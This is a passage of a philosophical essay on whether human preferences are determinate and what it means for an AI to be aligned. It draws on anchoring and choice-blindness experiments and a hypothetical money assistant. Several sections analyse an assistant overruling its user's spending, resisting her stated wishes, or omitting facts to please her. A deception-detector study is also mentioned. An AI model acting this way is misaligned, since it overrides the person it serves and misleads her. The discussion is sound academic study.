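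Uncertainty about the products can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared with something the participants had just experienced. In one experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to a high-pitched scream through headphones. The experimenters asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. When they then set their own prices, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise would last longer, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds. Auctions didn't close it either, because bids within each auction moved closer together but around a price that depended on the number the bidders had heard at the start.

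This finding has not held up as well as preference reversals. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the test in a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, with goods that students there might want. In the original experiment, the correlations between people's numbers and their prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In the repeat, they ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 among 79 students who named selling prices, and were all close to zero among 78 who named buying prices. The figures were also unstable. For a financial calculator, sellers with the highest numbers asked 2.9 times as much as sellers with the lowest, but buyers with the highest numbers offered only 0.7 times as much as buyers with the lowest. Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect on prices for lotteries.

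Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the number people were shown and the price they gave. The correlation was 0.42 when the number had some bearing on the product and 0.21 when people could see that it was random, which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in their prices. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a larger meta-analysis of many kinds of judgment, reports a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the number was random or when people had incentives. A random number therefore probably does move people's prices a little, but the threefold differences in the original class are a poor guide to how much. They are also poor support for detailed claims, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's remark that the bias seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

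Even taken at face value, the original results don't show that people lack preferences in general. In a further experiment with the noise, Ariely and colleagues asked 90 MIT students to rank it among other annoyances. On average it came just after missing a bus by a few seconds and just before finding that the milk was spoiled. The students' social security numbers had strongly affected the payment they demanded for listening, but had no detectable effect on this ranking. The students seem to have known how much they disliked the noise compared with other annoyances, but not what that dislike was worth in dollars.

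The experiments weaken the case for inferring preferences from orderly behavior. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 point that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a good when its price rose. If consistency can come from chance or memory, choices that fit a single ranking don't show that the ranking existed before the choices.

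### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent when the researchers counted every later sign of suspicion. Participants were no better at spotting swaps when the two faces looked quite different.

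Participants explained choices they had not made as confidently and in as much detail as choices they had made. Some mentioned features that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

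*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains, and that people may like a rejected option more after an experimenter has passed it off as their choice. Conversely, *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected a face they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong action, and that this too changed their later preferences.

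*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, December 2025) challenges the claim that people fail to notice the swaps. In a computer version of the experiment, 41 participants each saw eight swapped photographs of various subjects, and they objected to 56 percent of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later revealed the trick and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified 84 percent of them, with few false alarms. The ten people who had never objected still identified nearly seven of the eight swaps on average, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including those they had not objected to.

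Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people often notice the swaps and don't report them. The evidence is strong for photographs but weaker for faces, which the original study used. In a second experiment, 23 people later identified only 29 percent of the swaps they had not reported, and the main evidence that they had noticed more is that their pupils widened. Pupils can widen from surprise, but someone might be surprised without realizing that the picture was not the one they chose. Also, the photograph task asked people which picture *others* had rated as more beautiful, so it tested their memory of a guess more than their knowledge of a preference.

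People could still have had a preference when they chose, even if choice blindness were as common as the 2005 study suggests. A participant may have liked the blonde woman better for three seconds and then forgotten. But choice blindness does weaken the evidence we get from asking people about their reasons. Joan gave a decent reason for turning down each hospital. If people can give sincere and detailed reasons for choices they never made, her explanations are weaker evidence of what moved her than she or her friends might suppose.

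### Removing errors to find a true preference

Many behavioral economists think people have sensible preferences that their psychology prevents them from acting on. On this view, an adviser should estimate the resulting errors, correct for them, and follow the preferences that remain. Critics call this preference purification.

Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a version for medical decisions in 2001. Suppose a patient is indifferent between living with a chronic illness and having an operation with a 90 percent chance of curing him and a 10 percent chance of killing him. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, expected utility theory gives life with the illness a value of 0.9. But by one widely used estimate, people making such decisions treat a 90 percent chance as if it were about 71 percent. If so, the patient's answer really implies a value of 0.71.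 A doctor who makes this correction would recommend an operation with an 80 percent chance of success, which the patient himself would refuse. (The full method also corrects for the extra weight that people give to losses.)

The correction attributes the patient's odd treatment of probabilities to his planner and everything else to his reward function. His answers don't require this split, because he might care about certainty.

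Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the whole approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). In their view, it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Psychologists have studied the shell in detail but have not found the agent. Infante and his coauthors discuss Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever the staff display most prominently. A customer who takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front need not be mistaken about either food. If he had perfect attention, memory and self-control but the same feelings, he might still want cake more when it was right in front of him. Removing his errors would then leave no single ranking of cake and fruit. An economist who expects to find one assumes that only error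 can make a person's preferences depend on context.

Daniel Hausman replied the same year, in *On the Econ Within*, that an economist can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. If a customer takes the cake because he wrongly thinks it contains no nuts, we learn more about what would be good for him by asking what he would choose if he knew about the nuts. This is a fair defense of correcting particular mistakes, but it doesn't tell us how to rank cake and fruit for a customer who has made none.

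B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already suggested a way to do without hidden preferences in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when both are available. This rule leaves cake and fruit unranked for the customer, but it may place both above stale bread. It resembles Lewis's cautious policy of crediting Karl with only the desires that every tied interpretation assigns him. It also needs a normative assumption, because somebody has to decide which choices to count. Counting a choice that the customer made after misreading a label may remove a ranking that he would insist on.

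### Preference as a summary of choices

A more radical reply is that preferences are not mental states at all. On the behavioral reading, common in economics, to prefer one thing to another is just to choose it or be disposed to choose it. *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Thoma 2021) defends this reading even for people who want to explain actions by beliefs and desires.

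We usually explain actions by broad desires, as when we say that someone picked up a mug because she wanted coffee. Decision theory needs preferences between far more specific outcomes, such as having coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a mental attitude toward each of these outcomes, even when they act deliberately and for good reasons. She proposes that we use the preferences in decision theory to summarize a pattern of choices, and then infer broader desires from the pattern. The summary works equally well for choices that come from habit, impulse or careful thought, and economists have also applied it to rats and pigeons.

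Infante and his coauthors' objection does not apply to this reading, because it involves no inner agent. But the reading can't help anyone who wants to purify preferences, because a choice can't misrepresent a preference if the preference is nothing more than the choice. It also applies only to people who choose consistently. The student who could have lost 150 points again and again has no single ranking for it to summarize. The reading doesn't support interpretivism about desires either, because Thoma allows for more basic desires behind the pattern of choices, and a realist could say that those are the inner states that matter.

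### The search for value in the brain

If people have a ranking of options before they are asked, neuroscientists might be able to find it in the brain. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between different amounts of different juices. They worked out from each monkey's choices how much of one juice it would trade for another. They found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes, whose activity rose or fell with the value of the chosen juice, whichever juice it was. Many researchers believe the brain converts all options to a common scale of value and compares them.

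Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv dispute this in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2021). They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value, but argue that this doesn't show that the neurons represent value or that the brain uses it to choose. The activity could instead reflect attention or excitement, which are also greater for better options. People who follow a simple rule, such as taking the bet with the better odds, don't need to work out what each bet is worth. An animal can also learn directly what to do in each situation, as some reinforcement learning programs do, without estimating the value of its options.

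The best answer to the worry about correlation is an experiment published in 2020 by Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues, who passed electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. A weak current made the monkeys choose as if one of the offers had become more valuable, and a strong current made their choices more erratic. Activity in this region therefore affects choice. But a current that made one offer more noticeable might have a similar effect, so Hayden and Niv's alternative is still possible.

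Even conclusive evidence that the brain values options on a common scale would not show that people have a fixed ranking of them. The brain could calculate values on the spot, and give the same cake a higher value when the cake is at the front of the counter. Realism about goals could also be true even if Hayden and Niv are right that the brain has no common scale, since a person without one could still want coffee and fear pain.

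### Several wants without one ranking

There is good evidence that people have no single fixed ranking of options, at least for small gambles they have no settled habit of choosing between. But psychologists mostly explain this by what goes on inside people. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, the task affects which features of a bet have the most influence. According to Ariely and colleagues, a person's first answer has a lasting effect on later ones. A realist can accept all of this. The student with the roulette bets may want both a near-certain win and a big prize, and the question may determine which desire prevails. Both desires can be real states of his mind, regardless of how he is best interpreted, even if they conflict or change from hour to hour.

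An interpretivist has to describe the same student differently. Davidson held that transitivity is part of the meaning of "prefers", as it is of "longer than". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his advice that, unless we can find another use for the numbers, we must "strive to interpret" such words so that transitivity holds. His interpreter could say that the student prefers the safer bet as a chooser and the riskier one as a seller, or that he has no preference between them. The data are consistent with both descriptions but don't establish either. Concluding from the instability alone that there is no fact about what the student wants would again mean inferring missing facts from missing evidence.

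The realist's position has a drawback. If Joan's excitement at a letter from Lisbon and her dread of signing a contract both express real desires, a complete list of her desires doesn't show what she wants overall. (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences capture human values well, and propose aligning AI with something else.) Her answer may also depend on how her assistant asks about the offer. It could ask whether she would rather work in Lisbon or Leeds, or what salary would persuade her to move. If Joan is like the students with the bets, she may turn Lisbon down when asked the first question, but answer the second with a salary the hospital has already offered.

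## What matches what when both goals are attributed

An assistant that wanted Joan to move could ask her about salary, and one that wanted her to stay could ask her to choose between the cities. To say whether either assistant is aligned with Joan, we need to know what it wants as well as what she wants. Interpretivism applies to the assistant too, and recent work on language models suggests that their goals are at least as hard to determine as hers.

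### Two relations and four combinations

On a given matter, such as what happens to Ruth's spare money this evening, the *de re* and *de dicto* readings of Christiano's definition describe different relations:

- *De re*: there is some outcome x such that the person wants the AI to bring about x, and the AI is trying to bring about x.
- *De dicto*: the AI is trying to bring about whatever the person wants it to bring about, under that description.

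Only *de re* alignment is a match between two goals. *De dicto* alignment depends only on the AI's goal, which is about the person's goal. What the person wants determines whether a *de dicto* aligned AI succeeds, but not whether it is aligned.

A very simple machine can have the *de re* kind without the other. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) suggests that even a thermostat plausibly has a goal, such as a temperature of 70 degrees, in a sense of "goal" that doesn't require a mind. If its owner wants it to keep the room at 70 degrees, their goals match *de re*. But the thermostat isn't trying to give her what she wants, since it would still aim at 70 degrees if she were too hot.

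One can be a realist or an interpretivist about each side, which gives four accounts of what makes *de re* alignment true:

| | Realism about the person | Interpretivism about the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Realism about the AI** | A state in the AI and a state in the person have the same content | A state in the AI has the content that the best interpretation of the person assigns to her |
| **Interpretivism about the AI** | The best interpretation of the AI assigns it the content of a state in the person | The best interpretations of the AI and of the person assign them the same content |

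For *de dicto* alignment only the choice of row matters.

People who ask whether a system is *really* aligned are probably assuming realism about both sides, but mixed positions aren't strange. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ask how to test a tool for catching deliberate deception. A system deceives deliberately only if it has beliefs and aims, so they need an account of both, and they adopt Dennett's predictive test. Someone could accept this test for language models and remain a realist about Ruth. Someone else could hold the opposite combination, believing that engineers can read an AI's goals from its memory or internal activity but that there is nothing of the kind to read in Ruth.

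### What a match between attributions depends on

Even if human values and an AI's goals are both attributed through interpretation, the claim that the two attributions agree can be true or false, as it can for two translations of a letter. But that requires specifying what the attributions are based on, what makes each one correct, and how to compare them.

Davidson starts interpretation from behavior, and Lewis starts from physical facts. As Chalmers notes, people who study AI systems have added a third approach, computational interpretation, which starts from a network's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. In practice we have only Ruth's conduct and conversation to go on, but we can know nearly everything about the computation inside her assistant. For a realist, this means only that we know more about the assistant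 than about Ruth. For an interpretivist, the best interpretation of the relevant facts determines what Ruth wants, so the choice of facts can change the answer. If two interpretations are equally good given her conduct, facts about her brain might make one of them better.

The standard of interpretation may also allow several readings of the AI or the person. We can extend Lewis's cautious policy for tied interpretations to this case. The AI and the person match if they match on every pairing of these readings, and they don't match if they match on none. If they match on only some pairings, there is no fact about whether they match.

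Chalmers revives Lewis's format for reporting the results of interpretation. Each entry gives a proposition that Karl believes or desires, to what degree, and when. It identifies the proposition by a sentence, in our language or Karl's, that expresses it in a given context. To compare Ruth with her assistant, we need an entry for each of them in the same language.

Even then, the same words may describe different goals. Both entries might read "Ruth's money is saved", but perhaps the assistant aims to keep the balance of one particular account from falling, while Ruth wants a cushion in case she loses her job. On most evenings, these goals lead to the same actions. They conflict when another bank offers a better rate, because the assistant would then resist moving the money. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Charlie Steiner lists comparing preferences across ontologies (different ways of dividing up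 the world) among the unsolved problems of teaching human values to AI.

Degrees are a problem too. Chalmers notes that we can measure belief on an absolute scale, from 0 to 1, but that there is no obvious scale of this kind for desire. It therefore makes little sense to say that the assistant wants saving exactly as much as Ruth does. We can only compare what each of them would give up for it. Suppose Ruth wants to save, but not if it means missing a friend's birthday dinner, while the assistant puts saving above everything. They agree until the friend's birthday. In terms of reward functions, the strictest kind of match requires that

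R_assistant = a · R_Ruth + b, for some positive a and any b,

since only the units and the zero point then differ. For a single evening it is enough that the same action scores highest on both.

There may also be a limit to how precisely we can specify either goal. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who gets to the office and says he left his keycard at home. Many propositions could describe his belief, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in the cupboard, or in a coat pocket, and there may be no deeper truth about which one he believes. Ruth may likewise want to save without wanting any particular sum by any particular date. She and her assistant could then definitely match on "more money later", but there would be no answer to whether they match on anything more exact.

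### Whether one standard has to serve both

Christiano's formula uses "wants" for the person and "tries" for the AI, so its wording doesn't require the same standard for attributing both goals. But whether the AI counts as aligned can depend on whether the same standard is used.

Suppose that Ruth's first assistant learned to handle her money by imitating her. It saved on evenings when she was rested and spent on evenings when she was tired. A strict standard makes an agent as rational as possible, however peculiar its goals then have to be. By this standard, an agent that behaves in this way wants to save on rested evenings and spend on tired ones. A lenient standard allows an agent some lapses if this gives it a more intelligible goal, so by this standard the agent wants to save and sometimes slips. Applied to Ruth and her imitator, the two standards give these results:

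| | Assistant read strictly | Assistant read leniently |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth read strictly** | Match | No match |
| **Ruth read leniently** | No match | Match |

Ruth and the assistant do exactly the same things, so interpreters who apply the same standard to both will attribute the same goal to both, provided the standard is based only on conduct. Interpreters who are lenient with Ruth and strict with the assistant will conclude that she wants to save and that it wants to spend her money whenever she is tired.

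The guaranteed match doesn't support using a common standard. By the same reasoning, a program that perfectly imitated a compulsive gambler who wanted to stop gambling would want to stop too. The lenient interpreters can also justify treating Ruth differently from the assistant, because they excuse her lapses on the basis of what tiredness does to people, and the assistant doesn't get tired. If they look beyond conduct, they can apply the same lenient standard to both and still find that the goals don't match.

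It is less clear how to apply the parts of a standard that rely on what is normal for a kind of creature, as Lewis's typical causal roles do. We would have to decide whether the assistant's kind includes all language models or only those that learned by imitating savers. Smith and colleagues describe a related difficulty. We can often work out what an animal believes from what it does, because it probably wants to feed, flee, fight or mate. We have no such list for language models, and a model's training objective is no better a guide to its goals than reproductive fitness is to ours.

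Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for an AI to desire anything. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, compare two sets of criteria. The first, which they take from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, requires a state that has content, has effects, and mostly behaves as common sense expects of a desire, for example by leading the system to act in ways that would bring about what it desires if its beliefs were true. The second, which Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use, lists eight features and requires a system to have enough of them. They include taking pleasure when the desired thing seems to be the case, believing that it is good, and having one's attention caught by information about it. Cappelen and Dever think language models pass. But a critic who gave more weight to pleasure could say that Ruth's assistant has no desires,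 and so can be neither aligned nor misaligned with her by motive. By the first set of criteria, the same assistant might match her perfectly.

We can coherently use different standards for people and language models, and the differences between them may make this unavoidable. But if we do, "the assistant wants what Ruth wants" is incomplete until we say which standard we used for each.

### The assistant that blocks spending

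Ruth's current assistant blocks her spending on evenings when she is tired. She has asked it to manage her money however she wants it managed, so what she wants from it depends on what she wants done with the money. Suppose reading A, on which she wants to save but fails when tired, ties with reading B, on which she wants to do exactly what she does.

The assistant has two plausible readings as well. Perhaps it simply wants the money saved. Or perhaps it wants whatever Ruth wants, and believes that she wants to save. These are the verdicts for a tired evening:

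| | A: Ruth wants to save | B: Ruth wants what she does |
|---|---|---|
| **The assistant wants saving** | Aligned *de re*, not *de dicto* | Not aligned in either sense |
| **The assistant wants whatever Ruth wants, and believes that to be saving** | Aligned in both senses; its belief is true | Aligned *de dicto*, not *de re*; its belief is false |

Whether the assistant is aligned *de re* depends only on how we interpret Ruth, so no discovery about the assistant's motives could settle it. If she wants to save, the assistant is trying to bring about what she wants, whether it cares about saving for its own sake or for hers. If she wants to spend when she is tired, it is working against her in either case. Whether the assistant is aligned *de dicto* depends only on how we interpret the assistant, so no discovery about Ruth could settle it.

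A realist about both Ruth and the assistant thinks one cell of the table is correct, even if nobody can find out which. Someone who is a realist about the assistant but an interpretivist about Ruth thinks there is a correct row but, since A and B tie, no correct column. On that view, there is no fact about whether the assistant is aligned with her *de re*.

Defenders of motivational alignment can therefore reply that if the assistant wants whatever Ruth wants, it is aligned *de dicto* on both readings of her. Christiano allows an aligned AI to make "moral or psychological errors", and on reading B the assistant has made a psychological one. If A and B tie, its belief that she wants to save is neither true nor false, but its motive is the same as before. Ruth's indeterminacy then affects only whether one of the assistant's beliefs is correct, not whether the assistant is aligned.

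### Telling the assistant's two readings apart

The reply works only if the assistant wants whatever Ruth wants, which is hard to show. Chalmers imagines a tool called a thought logger that would list an AI system's beliefs and goals as they arise. In his sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and so acquires the goal of making that move. A log for Ruth's assistant might contain just the goal of keeping her money saved. Or it might contain the goal of giving Ruth what she wants, followed by the judgment, with a credence of perhaps 0.9, that she wants to save.

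When the assistant blocks a payment, we can't tell from that which log is right, because interpretivists attribute beliefs and desires together. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that desiring something consists in a readiness to do what would probably achieve it if one's beliefs, "whatever they are", were true. If the beliefs are unrestricted, any conduct is compatible with wanting whatever Ruth wants. An assistant that sent her savings to a stranger might want whatever she wants and believe that she wants to be poor. Every AI could then be interpreted as *de dicto* aligned with everyone. This is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, except that it arises from attributing an odd belief to the AI rather than an odd planner to Ruth.

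The natural restriction is that the assistant's belief must respond to evidence about Ruth. Suppose she tells it, after a good night's sleep and a week's thought, that she likes spending on tired evenings and wants it to stop interfering. If the assistant wants whatever she wants, it should stop, or at least become less sure of itself. If it only wants the money saved, it should keep interfering or try to change her mind. Engineers can run this test on a thousand copies of the assistant, changing only Ruth's words. No such test is available for Ruth, because A and B agree about everything she would do in any situation.

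Engineers could also look inside Ruth's assistant. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found patterns of activity from which they could tell what was on each square. When they changed a pattern so that it stood for a white tile instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. If engineers could find the pattern that stands for "Ruth wants to save", they could change it and see whether the blocking stopped. This would combine evidence about what the pattern correlates with and what it causes. Chalmers reports that theories of content based on use alone often don't determine what a state represents, and that theorists increasingly appeal to both correlation and use.

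Friedman and Duede would not take the result as proof of a belief. A system might merely *accept* a claim, which means treating it as a good enough basis for action without believing it. For instance, the bank that supplies the assistant may have instructed it to assume that all customers want to save. The assistant would act on this assumption, so altering the pattern would change what it did. But it might keep the assumption no matter what Ruth told it, and then it would seem to be trying to do what the bank wants. Friedman and Duede think that only observation in many different settings can distinguish belief from acceptance, because belief follows the evidence and stays the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with the practical stakes.

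Language models are often inconsistent, and a slight change in the wording of a request can make one behave very differently. The assistant might stop blocking when Ruth says she would "like" to spend but keep blocking when she says she "wants" to. Goldstein and Levinstein consider such inconsistency potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two ways to handle it. One is to count each conversation as a separate agent with its own goals. Ruth would then have a new assistant every evening, and might be aligned with Tuesday's but not Wednesday's. The other is to look for a stable goal behind the changes, such as pleasing the user. That would add a row to the table, because pleasing Ruth differs from giving her what she wants. An assistant that wanted to please her might not mention a bank charge she would want to know about.

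Smith and colleagues add that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. When Ruth says that she has thought it over, the assistant may change its mind about her, or it may switch from playing a strict assistant to playing an indulgent one. Ruth's assistant is still an easier case than a chatbot in some respects, because it approves or blocks real payments. A chatbot can contradict itself without ever doing anything that shows which statement it believed.

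The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) argues that interpretivists face a problem that such tests can't solve. Incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, so a thought log would depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretivism or defend constraints strict enough to leave a single set. But it gives no example of an AI agent with two such sets, and the readings of Ruth's assistant are not a clear example, because they predict different responses to what she says. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that language models may be so unlike the minds we know that there is no determinate fact about how words such as "desire" apply to them, a problem that would be harder to resolve by testing.

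In the test with Ruth's statement, we also assume that what she says when rested is good evidence of what she wants. Someone who gives equal weight to what she says when tired will expect a well-meaning assistant to respond to that too. So we need a standard for what Ruth wants before we can judge whether the assistant's belief responds properly to the evidence. An interpreter can keep the standard for the person separate from the standard for the AI when checking for a *de re* match, but an account of *de dicto* alignment has to include the first in the second.

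### An aim without a definite object

The *de dicto* reply may seem only to hide the difficulty. "What she wants" looks like a description that should pick something out, but if A and B tie, it picks out nothing definite for tired evenings. How, then, can the assistant have a definite aim?

In general, though, an aim doesn't need an object that exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* points out that people can want and search for a fountain of eternal youth even if there isn't one, but can stumble across one only if it exists. An aim doesn't need a particular object either. Oedipus can seek a member of his family without seeking anyone in particular, but he can't embrace a member of his family without embracing a particular person. Similarly, someone can try to do what a person wants even if there is nothing the person wants, and without aiming at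 any particular thing the person wants.

But a person looking for the fountain knows what would count as finding it. The assistant needs to know something similar, and to a large extent it can. Under both A and B, Ruth wants to save on rested evenings and doesn't want the assistant to give her money away. Its aim therefore has definite successes and failures, with a gap on tired evenings. Similarly, suppose an explorer sets out to find the source of a river that begins as two equally long streams. She is trying to find the source all along, and going downstream would definitely be a mistake, even though neither stream has the better claim to be the source.

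The objection is stronger if the standard of interpretation varies with the interpreter's purpose, as it does on the view we drew from Curry. A bank that asks what Ruth wants may care about what she will sign, and a therapist about what she will still endorse in ten years. Two assistants could then both try to do "what Ruth wants" but have different aims. The gap would then not be confined to tired evenings, because the assistant would have no definite aim until someone said which sense of "wants" it was using.

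Another difficulty arises if the assistant learns that A and B tie. It can't go on trying to discover which reading is correct, just as an explorer who finds that the streams are equal can't go on looking for *the* source. It also shouldn't give each reading a probability of one half, as if only one were correct. Steiner makes the general point that several models of a person can be acceptable descriptions without being rival guesses at a hidden fact.

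Robert Williams, whose theory of interpretation makes people as rational as possible, has also studied how to act when one knows that there is no fact of the matter. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), he argues that a rational agent has to decide arbitrarily in such cases, but that the choice then constrains what the agent may choose later. In one version of the paper, he considers Alpha, who is entirely selfish and must decide whether to make a small investment that would greatly benefit Omega, when it is indeterminate whether Alpha will survive as Omega.

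On this account, Ruth's assistant should pick a reading at random and keep to it. Over ten tired evenings, with one point at stake each time, an assistant that always blocks her spending loses nothing under reading A and ten points under reading B. One that tosses a coin every evening can expect to lose five points under each. The coin-tosser avoids the worst result, which is what matters if one reading is true and the assistant doesn't know which. But if neither is truer, the assistant that keeps to its choice does what Ruth wants under one admissible reading, while the coin-tosser will almost certainly fail under both. Under the other reading, though, the assistant would overrule Ruth on every tired evening because of a single arbitrary choice, and it would still be aligned by the *de dicto* definition.

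## Whether indeterminate human values leave nothing to align with

Some people conclude that if there is no fact about what a person wants, an AI has nothing to be aligned with. If Ruth's assistant can toss a coin, overrule her every evening she is tired, and still count as aligned, the concept of alignment may no longer be meaningful.

### An argument that works in both directions

A short version of the argument appears in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a 2024 post by John Wentworth about whether advanced AI will think in concepts we could translate into our own.

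In those comments, Charlie Steiner compares people to thermostats. We can say that a thermostat wants the temperature to match its setting, but we can take this to mean the temperature at its own sensor, in the whole room or in the whole world. When it breaks, we can say either that it has changed its mind or that it would want somebody to repair it. Steiner thinks a superintelligent AI would be in the same position with us. It could predict us and talk to us perfectly well, but it would need extra assumptions to settle on one story about what we want.

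Another commenter replied that a goal has to apply to situations that haven't happened. The commenter argued that a thermostat has no goal because there is no fact about which situations would satisfy it, while people do have goals because some things are incompatible with what we want and others are necessary for it. Steiner answered that it is easy to say what a given goal requires but hard to say which goal a given human has. For example, he drives a car despite the risk to his life. Perhaps he really wants to survive and drives because he has a poor feel for statistics, or perhaps he judges the risk well and wants something more complicated than survival.

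The commenter still thought there was a fact about what Steiner wanted overall, even if it was hard to predict. Otherwise, the commenter said, there would be no fact about whether an AI was aligned with him, and therefore no alignment problem. The argument has three premises:

1. There is no fact about what a person wants overall.
2. If there is no such fact, there is no fact about whether an AI is aligned with that person.
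3. If there is no fact about whether any AI is aligned with anyone, there is no alignment problem.

The commenter thinks there obviously is an alignment problem, and concludes that premise 1 is false. Someone who was sure of premise 1 could instead conclude that alignment researchers have no problem to solve. Both conclusions depend on premises 2 and 3.

### Wanting things without wanting anything overall

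Interpretivism does not imply premise 1, because on its single-reading form there is always a fact about what a person wants. To get from interpretivism to premise 1, we have to add that several readings of a person tie and that they conflict. Interpretivism also differs from eliminativism, which holds that "belief" and "desire" belong to a false theory of the mind and that, strictly speaking, nobody has ever wanted anything. Interpretivists think people do have goals and desires, and offer an account of what having them consists in.

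Even then, a lot depends on the word "overall", because knowing what Joan wants overall would require a complete ranking of everything that could happen to her. She could lack such a ranking and still definitely want some things more than others. Similarly, the summit is definitely part of a hill and the harbor definitely isn't, even though there may be no fact about exactly where the hill begins.

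A person's wants are *partially* indeterminate if the admissible readings of them agree about some comparisons and disagree about others. They are *totally* indeterminate if the readings agree about no comparison. The commenter already accepts something like partial indeterminacy, since they allow that many things may be neutral, neither required nor ruled out by a person's goals. The experiments on preferences support at most partial indeterminacy. Nearly all the students whose prices followed their social security numbers still valued the better wine above the ordinary one.

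### Verdicts that hold on every reading

Suppose that the only admissible readings of Ruth are A, on which she wants to save and fails when tired, and B, on which she wants to do exactly what she does. We can then count a comparison between two assistants as settled if it comes out the same on both readings. This extends Lewis's cautious policy for tied interpretations. The regret of the four assistants we considered earlier, on A and on B, gives these results:

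| Assistants compared | Better on A | Better on B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies Ruth / always spends | Copies | Copies | Copying is better |
| Always saves / reverses what she does | Saves | Saves | Saving is better |
| Always saves / always spends | Saves | Equal | Spending is never better |
| Copies Ruth / reverses what she does | Equal | Copies | Reversing is never better |
| Always saves / copies Ruth | Saves | Copies | None |
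| Reverses what she does / always spends | Reverses | Spends | None |

For example, an assistant that always spends loses 2 points on reading A and 1 on reading B, while one that copies Ruth loses 1 point on A and none on B. We can say that Ruth would be better off with the assistant that copies her without knowing which reading is right, or whether either is.

Premise 2 is therefore false when indeterminacy is only partial. The same point applies to the assistant's motives. On both readings, Ruth wants to save on rested evenings, so an assistant that is trying to spend her money on such an evening is definitely not trying to do what she wants. *De re* alignment is indeterminate only on tired evenings.

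The result depends on excluding reading C, on which Ruth wants not to save. On that reading, an assistant that always spends is perfect, so if we admitted C, we could no longer say that copying is better. If we admitted every reward function, we could never say that one policy was better than another, because the opposite reward function would always reverse their ranking.

So premise 2 is nearly true if human values are totally indeterminate. An AI might still want whatever Ruth wanted, and so be aligned with her *de dicto*, but nothing it did could count as succeeding or failing. Anyone who thought Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem settled the question of human goals would have to accept this. But every standard of interpretation that philosophers have seriously proposed excludes some reward functions.

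Premise 3 is also too strong. Suppose every AI system anyone could build was indeterminately aligned with Ruth on at least one matter. Nobody could then build a system that was definitely aligned with her in every respect. But people could still build one that was definitely misaligned with her, such as one that emptied her account on a rested evening, and preventing that is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

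The commenter's argument from the reality of the alignment problem therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the commenter intended. If you are confident that some possible AI would definitely be misaligned with you, you can conclude that your wants are not totally indeterminate, but not that there is a fact about what you want overall.

### Goodhart's law without true values

Steiner referred the commenter to *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of posts he published in 2021 and later rewrote. In it he tries to explain what a badly aligned AI gets wrong without assuming there is a single standard it fails to meet.

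Goodhart's law, as LessWrong's *Goodhart's Law* explains it, is that a stand-in for something we value stops being a good stand-in once we optimize for it. In the usual story, Soviet officials judged a factory by how many shoes it made, and the factory switched to making large numbers of tiny shoes. Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four ways in which this can happen, using one symbol for the true goal and another for the proxy. Suppose a school system judges children's education by a short test:

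- *Regressional*: the children with the very best scores are partly just lucky, so selecting for scores also selects for luck.
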